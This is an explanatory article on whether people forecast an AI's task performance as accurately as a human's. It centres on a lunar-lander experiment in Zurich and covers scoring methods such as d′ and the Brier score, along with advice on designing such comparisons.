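# How well people predict the performance of AI systems compared with other people's and their own

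## What does it mean to predict an AI's performance?

To predict an AI system's performance is to say how well it will do a task before seeing how it did. For example, *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) asked 119 students in Zurich to predict landings in a video game in which a small spacecraft descends towards the moon and has to come to rest between two flags. The students watched the first part of each descent, then the video stopped and they had to say whether the craft would land safely or fail. An AI flew some of the landings and a human pilot flew the others.

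The predictor is the person who makes the forecast, and the performer is whoever flies the craft. A predictor can forecast the performance of an AI, another person, or themselves on another attempt. Predictability is how accurately predictors forecast a given performer. It depends on both the predictor and the performer, since the same AI may be much easier to predict for the engineers who trained it than for someone who started using it an hour ago. Whether people can predict an AI as well as they predict one another matters most when someone has to watch the AI and step in, because a supervisor who does not see a failure coming will usually step in too late.

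### Four kinds of forecast

Predicting the landing only requires saying whether one attempt will succeed or fail, so a random guess will be right half the time on average. A predictor can be right about the landing without knowing which engine the pilot will fire next.

People can also predict a score over many attempts. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated how many questions another performer had got right. That performer was an AI for half of the workers and another person for the other half. Mistakes about individual questions can cancel out in the total, so someone who correctly estimates nine out of twelve may still be wrong about which nine. Such an estimate is good enough for choosing between two assistants but not much use for deciding which answer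 to double-check.

People can also predict an AI's next action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a small strategy game in which an AI had to attack something in one of the four quarters of a map. At each of 14 points in the game, 124 people without training in AI predicted which target it would pick, then saw what it did. Predicting the target requires some idea of the AI's goal, and the quality of the attack doesn't affect whether the prediction is correct.

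The remaining kind is a choice with no answer that is right for everyone. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) gave people economic problems such as whether to take a smaller payment sooner or a larger one later, and how much risk to accept for a higher return. The participants first chose for themselves and then forecast what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a user. These forecasts can still be right or wrong, because they can be compared with what the chatbot chose. The experimenters paid a bonus to anyone whose forecast came close enough to the average choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

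Percentages from these different prediction tasks can't be compared directly. A score of 50% is no better than chance on a landing, but it is twice what random guessing would achieve in the four-way strategy game. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research programme under that name, uses "predictability" more broadly, for everything from a single user's query to the abilities of the whole field several years ahead. Comparing AI with people makes sense mainly at the single-query end of that range, where both can attempt the same task.

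### Forecasting and checking

A prediction is a forecast if the predictor has not yet seen the result, even if the result already exists. For example, people predicted the outcomes of moon landings that had already been recorded.

Checking an AI's work means judging it once it is finished, as when someone reads a chatbot's answer and decides whether it is right. The checker has more information than the predictor, but may need much of the skill that the task itself required. The predictor sees only the question or the start of the attempt, but still has time to act. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of passengers about to travel into the mountains in a self-driving car, in rain and fog. They want to know before they leave whether the car will get them there safely. Checking the outcome at the end of the trip would be accurate, but too late to help them decide whether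 to go.

Moros-Daval, in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, writes that chatbot users must oversee what the models produce and also calibrate what they expect of them. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about a 2024 paper in *Nature*, the researcher Wout Schellaert warned that people rely too much on such models and fail to recognise their wrong results. To the extent that this warning about the models of 2024 still holds, users depend more on knowing in advance where a model is likely to go wrong.

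Predicting a landing after watching part of it falls somewhere between the two. The video stopped at a random point between 50% and 75% of the way through each descent. The later it stopped, the more participants were reporting what they had seen rather than predicting.

### What counts as a good forecast

Most experiments on this question use what economists call real-effort tasks, which someone actually carries out, so the result depends on how well they do it. Standard examples are adding three numbers and counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight such tasks to 23 language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The models got every addition right but counted the zeros correctly only 27% of the time on average, although the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed 85%.

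Those figures are base rates, the share of attempts that succeed, or fail, in the set that the predictor has to forecast. The base rate determines how well a forecaster with no insight can score by making the same forecast every time. This is called the constant guess, and a forecaster who cannot beat it adds nothing. Anyone who always answered "right" for the models' additions would never make a mistake. In the moon-landing experiment, 12 of every 20 landings succeeded, so a participant who always answered "success" would have scored 60%.

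Some experimenters also ask predictors how confident they are. Predictors are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, someone who is "70% sure" of each of a hundred forecasts about moon landings is well calibrated if about seventy of the forecasts are correct. But a well-calibrated predictor may still be unable to tell which landings will succeed. If sixty of the hundred landings succeed, someone who gives every landing a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated.

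Perceived predictability is how accurate predictors believe their own forecasts are. A participant who correctly predicts 12 of 20 landings but thinks the number was 16 has an actual accuracy of 60% and a perceived accuracy of 80%. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measure it with a questionnaire of six statements, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner." They tried it on a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. When they added random noise to the program's scoring, people's forecasts of its labels got clearly worse, but people did not rate the program as any less predictable. A supervisor who doesn't realize that a system is hard to predict is worse off than one who does, because only the second has a reason to take precautions.

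Economists prefer to pay people for correct forecasts, as the moon-landing experimenters did. Each correct call earned eight points, worth eight Swiss francs, but only on two landings drawn at random at the end, one flown by the AI and one by the human. Since any landing might count, participants had a reason to try on all of them. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, review the reasons for paying. People with nothing at stake may give a default or a round number because thinking about an uncertain outcome takes effort. They may also shade their answers to protect their self-image or to justify something they have already done. Paying for accuracy gives them a reason to avoid both.

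How well payment works is less certain. Charness and colleagues found that elaborate payment schemes, designed so that honesty is in theory the best strategy, do no better overall than simply asking, probably because participants do not understand them. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that unpaid answers were more accurate than answers under either of two elaborate schemes. Charness and colleagues suspect that simple rules, such as a prize for a correct answer, do beat unpaid answers, but they say that very few studies have tested this. The moon-landing payments were of this simple kind. An unpaid forecasting study therefore deserves some extra caution, but the lack of payment alone is not a good reason to dismiss it.

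### Another person as the standard

If people correctly predict the outcome of 65% of an AI's landings, that score is hard to interpret. Always guessing the same outcome gives a minimum to compare it with, but a supervisor still couldn't tell from the score whether 65% is good enough. The score would also change if the video ran a little longer or the landings were less ambiguous.

Kandul and colleagues propose the predictability of humans as a "natural benchmark". This is useful because people already supervise other people. A driving instructor sits beside a learner, a senior surgeon stands behind a junior one, and everyone involved accepts the supervisor's imperfect ability to see a mistake coming. If the same people, given the same task and the same amount of video, predict an AI's performance less accurately than a human's, then the AI is harder to supervise in one respect. We couldn't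 learn this from either accuracy percentage alone. Kandul and colleagues did find that people predicted the AI less accurately.

The benchmark depends on which person serves as the standard, since a colleague of ten years is presumably easier to predict than a stranger on a recording. Kelly and colleagues took their human performers from a pilot study, using the five people with the best scores and the five with the worst, and then picked AI models of similar accuracy for comparison. Reaching the benchmark would show only that an AI is no harder to predict than a person, and people may be fairly bad at predicting each other. An AI that falls short of the benchmark may still perform better than the person, and Kandul and colleagues say that a loss in predictability has to be weighed against any gain in performance.

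### Predicting without understanding

Predicting how well an AI will perform is different from understanding how it works. Kandul and colleagues use "explainability" to mean a general understanding of how a system functions, which may or may not lead to better forecasts. People can also forecast from a track record alone. A commuter who has noticed that the 8:15 train runs late on Mondays can predict the next Monday quite well without knowing anything about the railway.

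A person can also understand a system without being able to predict what it will do. Schuff and colleagues give the example of a die. Someone can know exactly how it works and still not know what the next roll will be, because the remaining uncertainty is in the die and more study can't remove it. People often want an explanation after a failure, but a prediction has to come before it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that when a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure.

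Track records also have a weakness, which the same paper illustrates with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding and another as the fog gets thicker, so a passenger who looks at the map or out of the window can make a good forecast for either. Two others fail in patterns so irregular that there may be no usable rule for predicting them. Someone who knows only the average can only make the constant guess, giving the same forecast for every journey in every car.

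Predicting performance is harder when the next task is unlike the earlier ones. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that an employer learns little from a model's score of 85% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, about how it will do on work that differs from the exam. The paper proposes comparing what a task demands with what the performer can do. An athlete who can jump at most two metres high will probably fail at three, and we can predict this without having seen them try three metres. The prediction requires some understanding of the athlete, but only of how high they can jump, not of the muscles involved.

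### Two comparisons in one question

People's predictions of an AI's performance can be compared with their predictions of other people's performance or of their own. The moon-landing experiment, the best-known direct test, compared predictions of the AI only with predictions of other people. Participants each flew the craft for 30 practice rounds, and the experimenters recorded how they did but didn't ask them to forecast their own landings, so the data can't be used to tell whether participants found the AI harder to predict than themselves.

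People may predict an AI's performance better than other people's but not better than their own, so the two comparisons need separate answers. People know things about themselves that they cannot know about a stranger, such as whether they have heard of the Pre-Raphaelites, but they do not always predict their own behavior well. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use an AI assistant on 20% of easy tasks, but they used one on 38%.

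Kelly and colleagues' trivia study is the obvious source for the missing comparison because it collected estimates for all three performers. However, participants had different evidence for judging themselves than for judging the other performer. They estimated their own score just after answering the questions, when they could remember which answers they had guessed, but they had no such memory for the other performer. A third of them had only the questions to go by, while the rest also learned the other performer's score after each set, which could inform their later estimates. Participants' bonus depended on how accurately they judged the other performer. They earned nothing for judging themselves accurately, even though a wish to look good would distort those estimates most.

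A cleaner test would have people forecast their own result before they start, and pay them the same for this as for forecasting the AI's. An online test would also need to ensure that they do the task themselves. Belotti and colleagues found that, at typical online rates of pay, a participant could profitably hand all eight of the standard tasks in their study to a language model. If participants did so, the data on their "own performance" would partly reflect an AI's.

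## What did the lunar lander experiment find?

Kandul and colleagues ran the moon-landing experiment in a laboratory at ETH Zurich in June 2022. The 119 students were about 25 years old on average, and nearly two-thirds played video games for less than an hour a week. The game, lunar lander, is a standard test problem for programs that learn to control a machine. The player uses the keyboard to fire a main engine and side engines, and has a limited time to land. The experimenters picked a game that few students would know, so that everyone would have the same short experience of it before they started forecasting.

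### From playing to forecasting

Each student first saw a few examples of successful and failed landings, then flew the 30 practice rounds, with feedback between rounds but no pay.

The experimenters then told the students that an AI and a human pilot had both trained on the same game. Each student forecast 20 landings by the AI and 20 by the human, in two blocks, after watching the first part of each landing. For each student, the experimenters drew a random order of successes and failures and used it in both blocks, so the order couldn't make one performer easier to forecast than the other. They didn't reveal any outcomes along the way, so students couldn't learn from their mistakes.

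Before learning how they had done, the students guessed how many of their 20 forecasts in each block were correct. They earned a small bonus if their guess was within one of the true number. These guesses measure perceived predictability.

The experiment had two versions. In one, the screen always showed whether the AI or the human was flying. In the other, the students made the same forecasts without this information.

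### An AI with the same record and a different style

The AI was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It began by firing its engines at random. Over many games, the training adjusted the network to make a successful landing more likely. The experimenters set this goal and gave the AI no guidance about how to fly.

The AI flew quite differently from people. It tended to steer the craft outside the flags and then slide it along the ground to the middle, while people often tried to steady the craft in the centre of the screen and then lower it onto the pad. The experimenters had confirmed this difference in a pre-test.

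AI programs trained on lunar lander tend to be good at it, while people tend to be bad. If nearly all of the AI's recorded landings had succeeded, anyone who always guessed success would have scored well on them, so the experimenters gave both the AI's and the human's sets of recordings 12 successes and 8 failures. The human in the recordings was an expert, so the students compared the AI with a skilled stranger rather than another beginner.

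Matching made the comparison fairer but less like ordinary use. An AI that fails 40% of landings is probably worse than one the same training could have produced, and its failures may look different from the rare failures of a very reliable system.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The students forecast the human's landings more accurately than the AI's, both when the landings succeeded and when they failed. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts. The last row combines the two rows above it, weighted for 12 successes and 8 failures.

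| Outcome of the landing | AI, named | Human, named | AI, hidden | Human, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 61.6% | 69.8% | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failure | 54.2% | 65.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| All 20 landings | 58.6% | 68.2% | 58.2% | 65.8% |

All four differences between AI and human in the first two rows are statistically significant (p < 0.01). The students did better than random guessing in every condition, but their scores for the AI were just below the 60% from the constant guess.

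The students correctly predicted the outcome of about 12 of the AI's 20 landing attempts and 13 or 14 of the human's. A supervisor would care most about the failures. When the screen named the performer, the students predicted on average 5.3 of the human's 8 failures but only 4.3 of the AI's, compared with the 4 expected from tossing a coin.

Kandul and colleagues also estimated the gap with a regression, a statistical model that separates several possible influences on a result. They used 238 scores, two for each student, and fitted this equation:

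*share correct = baseline + effect of naming the performer + effect of a human performer + effect of the student's landing skill + the student's own general level + error*

The term for the student's general level accounts for some people being better forecasters than others, whoever is flying. Students' forecasts were 9 percentage points more accurate for the human than for the AI (effect 0.09, standard error 0.01), with a likely range of roughly 7 to 11 points.

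### Was it the label or the flying?

In the hidden version of the experiment, students didn't know whether a human or an AI was flying, but they still forecast the human more accurately, by 7.7 points. Their gap can't have come from knowing that the performer was an AI and, for example, expecting it to be flawless or to crash. Among students who did know who was flying, the gap was 9.6 points. In the regression, naming the performer changed overall accuracy by about one point, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

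The pattern of mistakes supports the same conclusion. The table implies that students who knew who was flying predicted success for about 55% of the AI's landings and about 55% of the human's. If the label had made them trust or distrust the AI, these two figures should differ. The students were equally optimistic about both but worse at telling which of the AI's landings would succeed.

Kandul and colleagues conclude that the AI's way of flying made it harder to predict, and they gave the same explanation in a summary for the Cognitive Science Society's 2023 conference. Halfway through a human's landing, a craft that is steady above the pad will probably land safely, and one that is tumbling to the side probably won't. The AI's craft may be outside the flags halfway through even when the landing is going well. To students who had just spent 30 rounds trying to keep their own craft in the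 middle, it would probably have looked out of place whether or not the landing was going well.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence against the label, because the experimenters didn't vary the flying style on its own, for example by training a second AI to land as people do. The AI's landings may also have been harder to forecast because their outcomes were decided later. A craft that still has to slide to the pad when the video stops can go wrong afterwards, and even someone who knew the AI's habits well might not predict that. If so, the students had trouble because the video contained less information about the result, not because they misread it.

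The label may also have contributed slightly to the gap in accuracy between AI and human. The regression estimates only the overall effect of naming the performer on accuracy, so it doesn't test whether the label widened that gap from 7.7 to 9.6 points. Some students in the hidden version may also have suspected that the craft sliding along the ground was the AI's.

### What the students thought of their forecasts

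The students didn't notice that they were worse at forecasting the AI. Their guesses about their own accuracy were almost the same for both performers, and the small differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82 when the screen named the performer and p = 0.96 when it didn't). These p-values don't prove that the guesses were equal, but the average guesses for the AI and the human probably differed by no more than about two points, while the students' actual accuracy at forecasting them differed by nine.

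On average, the students were not overconfident in their forecasts of the AI. The regression implies that a typical student expected to be right about 61% of the time for either performer. That is close to their actual accuracy for the AI and a few points too low for the human. They were wrong about the comparison mainly because they underrated their ability to forecast the human.

In an early abstract, Kandul and colleagues wrote that participants "overestimate their prediction skills". In the published paper, they wrote that participants do so "at times", which fits the data better. They even suggest that struggling with a difficult game may have helped the students judge their forecasts realistically.

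An underestimated gap can still matter, because people who don't see it have no reason to close it. Kandul and colleagues say this is why they asked about perceived predictability.

### Better players were only more confident

The students landed successfully in 10.5% of their practice rounds, and most of them never managed it. The game was also hard for the eight participants in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), a study of an AI assistant that helps people steer. When flying without help, they landed on target 14% of the time.

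In the regression, students' skill at landing the craft had practically no effect on how accurately they forecast whether someone else would land it, but it did affect their confidence. A student whose landing rate was 10 percentage points higher estimated their own forecasting accuracy to be about 2 points higher.

Suppose one student landed 12 of the 30 practice rounds and another landed none. According to the model, the first would expect to get one or two more forecasts right out of 20, but the two would actually do about equally well. Kandul and colleagues conclude that training people to do a task better won't necessarily help them predict how others will do it, and may leave them falsely confident that they can.

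That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Most students never landed, so the estimate depends heavily on the minority who did, and they were still beginners with about half an hour of practice. Within that range a large benefit from skill looks unlikely, but the experiment didn't test whether someone with hundreds of hours in the game would forecast better. The experimenters also measured skill without changing it, so students who landed more often may have differed in other ways. General confidence with video games, for example, could explain both their better flying and their higher opinion of their forecasts. Kandul and colleagues propose a follow-up experiment that would train some participants and compare them with untrained ones.

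The finding is still relevant to the common idea that the best person to supervise a task is someone who is good at it. In this experiment, a supervisor chosen for flying skill would have forecast the results no better than others, but with somewhat more confidence.

### How far the authors take it

Kandul and colleagues limit their main conclusion to AI systems that perform about as well as people but behave differently. They expect this to be common, because AI systems often solve problems in their own way. However, they tested only one AI on one game, a network trained only to land a spacecraft. An AI trained to imitate human players might have been as easy to predict as the players themselves. We can infer little from this experiment about how well people can predict the performance of a chatbot, which writes in a human style and can attempt thousands of tasks.

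They also say that their results don't mean people should replace AI systems. They had deliberately removed the AI's usual advantage in performance.

The payments are another limit. The students lost the same amount for missing a failure as for wrongly predicting one, so they had no reason to look especially hard for signs of trouble. Someone who supervises a reliable AI knows that most attempts will succeed and can concentrate on the failures. Kandul and colleagues suspect that the equal penalties may be why the AI was harder to forecast for successes and failures alike, and they suggest testing cases where one kind of mistake does more harm. They leave the connection between predicting an AI and controlling it to later research.

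### What followed

The results reached people who might use them before the paper came out. In November 2022, Serhiy Kandul presented the experiment to about 30 people from the Swiss armed forces, the federal administration and research, at a workshop on how security forces can keep control of increasingly autonomous machines (Schenk and Vörös, 2022, *Controlling Autonomous Systems in the Security Sector*).

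Three members of the team then used the experiment in an argument about military and rescue work, *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023). They reported that the students had also taken longer to forecast the AI's landings than the human's, which they took as another sign that the AI was harder to predict. They didn't say how much longer, and Kandul and colleagues left the timing out of the full paper a few months later.

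Christen and colleagues suggest reversing the usual arrangement, in which an AI acts and a person can overrule it. A person would make the decision, and an AI would step in if the person seemed to be making a clear mistake. One of their reasons is that human mistakes may be easier to predict. But the experiment only showed that people can predict a human pilot better than they can predict an AI. An AI supervisor would have to predict human mistakes, and the experiment didn't test whether an AI can do this. Christen and colleagues accept this, and say that an AI would first have to be at least as good as people at predicting human mistakes.

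*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites the team's work for the claim that people can't control an AI effectively unless they can predict it. But that claim was a premise of the lunar lander experiment, not a finding. The students made forecasts but couldn't stop a landing or take over the controls.

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication, so the evidence for the 9-point gap still comes from a single group of students. Other researchers can recheck the analysis using the data set that Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) published as *AI_human_predictability*, which lists every forecast, the actual outcome, and whether the AI or the human was flying.

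The closest independent support comes from He and colleagues' study of economic choices. In a supplementary experiment, 300 people in the United States forecast other people's choices. On average, their forecasts were substantially more accurate than the forecasts of the chatbot's choices that participants made in the main experiment. This agrees with the Zurich result, but it compares two separate groups of people, and it concerns what an AI will choose, not whether it will succeed.

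## How should such a comparison be designed and scored?

The gap in the Zurich experiment depended partly on how the experimenters chose the landings, scored the forecasts and paid the students. Different choices could have widened or narrowed the gap without changing anyone's ability to predict.

### Accuracy and the constant guess

Kandul and colleagues tested the students' accuracy against 50%, the score expected from a coin toss, and found it higher in all four conditions (p < 0.01). But always making the same guess would have scored 60%, slightly more than the students' forecasts of the AI, which scored 58.6% when the screen named the AI and 58.2% when it didn't. Kandul and colleagues mention this constant guess in a footnote and add that no student used it.

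The students still seem to have learned something from watching the AI. When the screen named it, they predicted success for 61.6% of the landings that succeeded and 45.8% of those that failed. These figures would have been about the same if they had learned nothing from the video. The students did worse than the constant guess because they often predicted failure although most landings succeeded, and they had no feedback to learn this from. The shortfall is also small enough to be due to chance.

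### Sensitivity

Percent correct mixes the ability to tell successes from failures with a leaning towards one answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint sights and sounds, separates the two. It assumes that each video leaves the predictor with an impression of how well the landing is going. Successful landings look better on average, but the impressions overlap, and the predictor answers "success" whenever the impression is good enough to pass some personal threshold. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average impression from successes and the average impression from failures, in standard deviations. The formula is

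*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The hit rate is the share of successful landings that the predictor called successes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failed landings that the predictor called successes. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who always answers "success" has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so they have no sensitivity, no matter what percentage they get right.

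For the AI, when the screen named it, z(0.616) is 0.295 and z(0.458) is −0.105, which gives a d′ of 0.40. The same calculation for all four conditions gives:

| Performer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, named | 61.6% | 45.8% | 0.40 |
| Human, named | 69.8% | 34.1% | 0.93 |
| AI, hidden | 58.6% | 42.5% | 0.41 |
| Human, hidden | 65.6% | 33.8% | 0.82 |

Kandul and colleagues didn't report d′. These values come from applying the formula to their published averages, so they describe the students as a group, not individual students.

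The students were about twice as sensitive to the human's success as to the AI's. If they were shown two of the AI's landings and told that exactly one had succeeded, they would pick the right one about 61% of the time, given their d′ of 0.40, compared with 74% for two of the human's landings. A predictor with the same sensitivity to the AI's success who knew the base rate and leaned towards "success" by the ideal amount would have forecast only about 62% of the AI's landings correctly, about two percentage points more than the constant guess.

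Calculating d′ from group averages usually makes it too low. For example, a predictor who leans heavily towards "success" might have a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 69%, while another who leans just as heavily towards "failure" might have rates of 31% and 7%. Each has a d′ of 0.98, but their average rates, 62% and 38%, give a d′ of 0.61. If the students' leanings varied more when they predicted the AI's performance, this could explain part of the gap in the table.

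The remedy is to calculate d′ for each person and then average the values. The public data set from Kandul and colleagues makes this possible. But each student saw only 12 successes and 8 failures by each performer, so one student's d′ for the AI would have a standard error of almost 0.6, more than the gap in d′ between the AI and the human.

The formula also gives no finite score for a student who gets all 12 successes right, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to each count, which turns 12 out of 12 into 12.5 out of 13. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) used this correction in a test where people and AI models tried to tell real portraits from artificial ones. It lowered the d′ of GPT-5.5 only from 2.49 to 2.42, but it lowered that of Claude Fable 5, which had caught every artificial portrait,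 from 5.50 to 3.41. A test is too easy or too short if its scores depend this much on the correction.

### Scoring probabilities

A yes-or-no forecast doesn't distinguish a predictor who is nearly certain from one who is guessing. An experimenter can instead ask for the chance of success and use the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the forecast and the result:

*Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²*

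The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives a landing an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

Suppose a predictor gives ten landings an 80% chance of success, and eight succeed, then gives ten others a 40% chance, and four succeed. The predictor's average Brier score over all twenty is 0.20. Someone who guessed the overall success rate, 60%, every time would score 0.24. The Brier skill score expresses the improvement as a share of the constant guess's score, which here is 1 − 0.20/0.24, or about 17%.

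Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that predictors get the best expected Brier score only by stating the true probabilities. Because it rewards honesty, the score is a good way to evaluate forecasts, but it isn't necessarily a good way to pay for them, since participants often misunderstand elaborate payment rules.

Brier scores for an AI and a human are comparable only if their base rates are similar. A constant forecast at the base rate scores 0.24 if 60% of attempts succeed but only 0.09 if 90% do. Forecasts of the more reliable performer will therefore look better even if forecasters have no insight into either one. Hoessly shows how easily this can hide differences in skill. A forecast ten percentage points off the true probability worsens the expected score by only 0.01, while a rise in the true probability from 10% to 20%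 worsens even a perfect forecaster's expected score by 0.07.

Hoessly also points out that a perfect forecaster may score no better than the constant guess when every attempt has about the same chance of success. This matters for the lunar lander because the outcomes of the AI's landings may have been less settled than the human's when the video stopped. Researchers could check this by training a statistical program on thousands of other landings and giving it the same partial videos. If the program also forecast the AI's landings less accurately than the human's, the AI's videos probably contained less information about the result. If it did equally well on both, the students were missing information in the AI's videos.

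*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), a guide to scoring image-analysis software, warns that rare events have little effect on the Brier score, so a predictor who ignores them can still score well. The score also can't treat one kind of mistake as worse than another, which a supervisor usually has to do. An experiment on supervision should therefore report accuracy separately for successes and failures, as Kandul and colleagues did.

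### One AI and one pilot

The students watched one AI and one human pilot. Their forecasts are good evidence that this AI was harder to predict than this pilot, but much weaker evidence about AIs and people in general.

Recruiting more students wouldn't have shown whether the result would hold with another pilot. The small p-values in the paper mean only that another group of similar students would probably find the same difference between these two performers. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes the same problem in experiments where people respond to photographs meant to represent a whole social group. The photographs are a sample, just as the participants are, but researchers seldom account for this in their analysis.

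Suppose human pilots vary in how predictable they are, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in d′, and AIs vary by the same amount. Even if AIs and people were equally predictable on average, one randomly chosen AI and one randomly chosen pilot would typically differ by around 0.4. The gap in Zurich was 0.53, so it could be mostly due to which two performers the experimenters used. With 20 AIs and 20 pilots, the same variation would typically produce a difference of only about 0.1 between the group averages. The figure of 0.3 is invented, and an experiment with one performer of each kind can't measure how much performers actually vary.

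An experiment with many performers needs a mixed model, a regression that accounts for several sources of variation at once. Vuorre, in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, shows that d′ is the slope in a type of regression for yes-or-no answers, and that this regression can also allow for differences among participants and among the items they judge. For the present comparison, the model could be

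*z(chance of answering "success") = leaning + average d′ × outcome + effect of performer type + gap × outcome × performer type + individual terms*

Outcome is +½ for a success and −½ for a failure, and performer type is +½ for a human and −½ for an AI. The gap is then d′ for the average human performer minus d′ for the average AI performer. The individual terms give each predictor and each performer their own leaning and d′, and allow for landings that mislead everyone. The model treats the performers as draws from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. If the pilots vary a lot, the estimate of the gap becomes less certain, as it should. Kandul and colleagues' regression had such a term only for the students.

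A larger sample of twenty networks, all trained the same way from different random starts, would represent that training method, not AI as a whole. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, including the AI version, the task and the participants. The guidelines also warn against relying on easily available participants and short artificial tasks, both of which the Zurich experiment used.

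### Matching the performers

Giving the AI and the human the same number of successes made the constant guess equally good for both, but it also removed the AI's usual advantage of failing less often.

If an AI lands safely 98% of the time, a predictor who always says "success" will be right 98% of the time without foreseeing a single crash. Compared with a human who succeeds 60% of the time, the AI would seem far more predictable, even though its failures might come as a surprise.

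Sensitivity avoids this problem in principle because it doesn't depend on the base rate, but an experimenter would have to show about 400 of this AI's landings to include eight failures. The experimenter could instead deliberately include more failures than would normally occur. That gives a usable estimate of d′, but the predictors would then see failures often, unlike a real supervisor, who has to watch for rare ones.

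An experimenter can match performers by selecting failures from a very good AI, or by using an AI from an earlier stage of its training, when it still failed often. The very good AI's failures may involve unusual situations that even a good pilot would struggle with, while the earlier AI's may be ordinary clumsiness. One kind may be easier to foresee than the other, so a study should report which it used, and ideally include both.

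### Choosing a task with something left to forecast

Matching is impossible if the AI always succeeds. Belotti and colleagues' test of 23 language models on eight standard tasks shows how often this now happens. The table gives the models' average accuracy and the score a predictor would get by always guessing "right" or always guessing "wrong", whichever scores higher.

| Task | Models' accuracy | Constant guess |
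|---|---|---|
| Add three numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Find two numbers in a grid that sum to 10 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Decode digits into letters | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Read distorted text | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Retype a string of special characters | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table | 27.2% | 72.8% |
| Solve a small Sudoku | 25.0% | 75.0% |

On the first four tasks, a predictor can improve on the constant guess little or not at all. Reading distorted text and the last three tasks leave more room for improvement, but less than the table suggests, because these averages combine strong and weak models. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 85% of the Sudokus, so a constant guess that it would succeed would be right 85% of the time. To do better, the predictor would have to work out which Sudokus GPT-5.2 would get wrong, and there may be no visible sign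 of which ones those are.

The time and length limits also affected these results. The models had 120 seconds and 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) for their reasoning and answer together, and Belotti and colleagues counted anything over these limits as wrong. A predictor who didn't know this might correctly judge that a model could solve a puzzle and still make the wrong forecast. Models also improve between versions (Google's Gemini Pro gained 22 percentage points from 2.5 to 3.1), so experimenters should measure the base rate on the exact version they will test, shortly before the study.

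People and language models also respond differently to experimental conditions. Models offered 50 cents per correct answer averaged 68.6%, about the same as the 68.1% they averaged when told there was no pay. People usually try harder for money, improve with practice and get tired. If the human performers are unpaid, predictors have to guess how motivated they were as well as how skilled. If the recordings come from a long session, predictors may notice the human improving or tiring, which they wouldn't see in the AI's recordings.

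### What the predictors see and know

The Zurich videos stopped between 50% and 75% of the way through each landing. The same fraction can reveal more about one performer's outcome than the other's. If the AI makes its decisive move near the end, the first three-quarters of its landing may reveal less than the first half of a human's does. If crashes tend to end sooner than safe landings, a short video also suggests a crash, even to someone who isn't watching the craft. Stopping every video at one of several fixed times before touchdown or crash would show how much warning a supervisor could expect.

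Whether to tell participants who is performing depends on the study's aim. Hiding this keeps their beliefs about AI from affecting their forecasts, but real supervisors nearly always know what they are supervising, and knowing may help them. A study needs both versions, as in Zurich, and should afterwards ask participants in the hidden version who they thought was flying. It should also mix the AI's and the human's landings for some participants, because people who watch twenty landings in a row by the same performer can get used to its style even without being told whose it is.

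The Zurich experiment gave students no feedback, so it measured how predictable the performers were to newcomers. Feedback after every landing would instead measure how quickly people learn to predict each performer, which is closer to most jobs but makes a single average harder to interpret. An experimenter who adds feedback would also have to use a different order of landings for each performer. In Zurich, both performers had the same sequence of successes and failures, so students given feedback could have remembered it from the first block and used it in the second.

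The students had just flown 30 rounds themselves. This gave them another kind of feedback, which probably taught them more about how people fly than about how the AI does. Letting predictors watch the same number of complete landings by each performer beforehand would correct this imbalance.

### What to pay for

A predictor's threshold for answering "success" can change. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that people can adjust such a threshold to the rewards for each kind of right and wrong answer. This is another reason to use d′ instead of percent correct.

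The Zurich students correctly predicted 66% of the named human's failures and wrongly predicted failure for 30% of that person's successes. Suppose the experimenters had paid extra for correctly predicting failures, and the students had lowered their threshold for predicting failure by half a standard deviation. They would have correctly predicted 82% of the failures and wrongly predicted failure for 49% of the successes. Their overall accuracy would have dropped from 68% to 63%, with no change in d′. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the payment had made the students worse at forecasting, when it had only made them more willing to predict failure.

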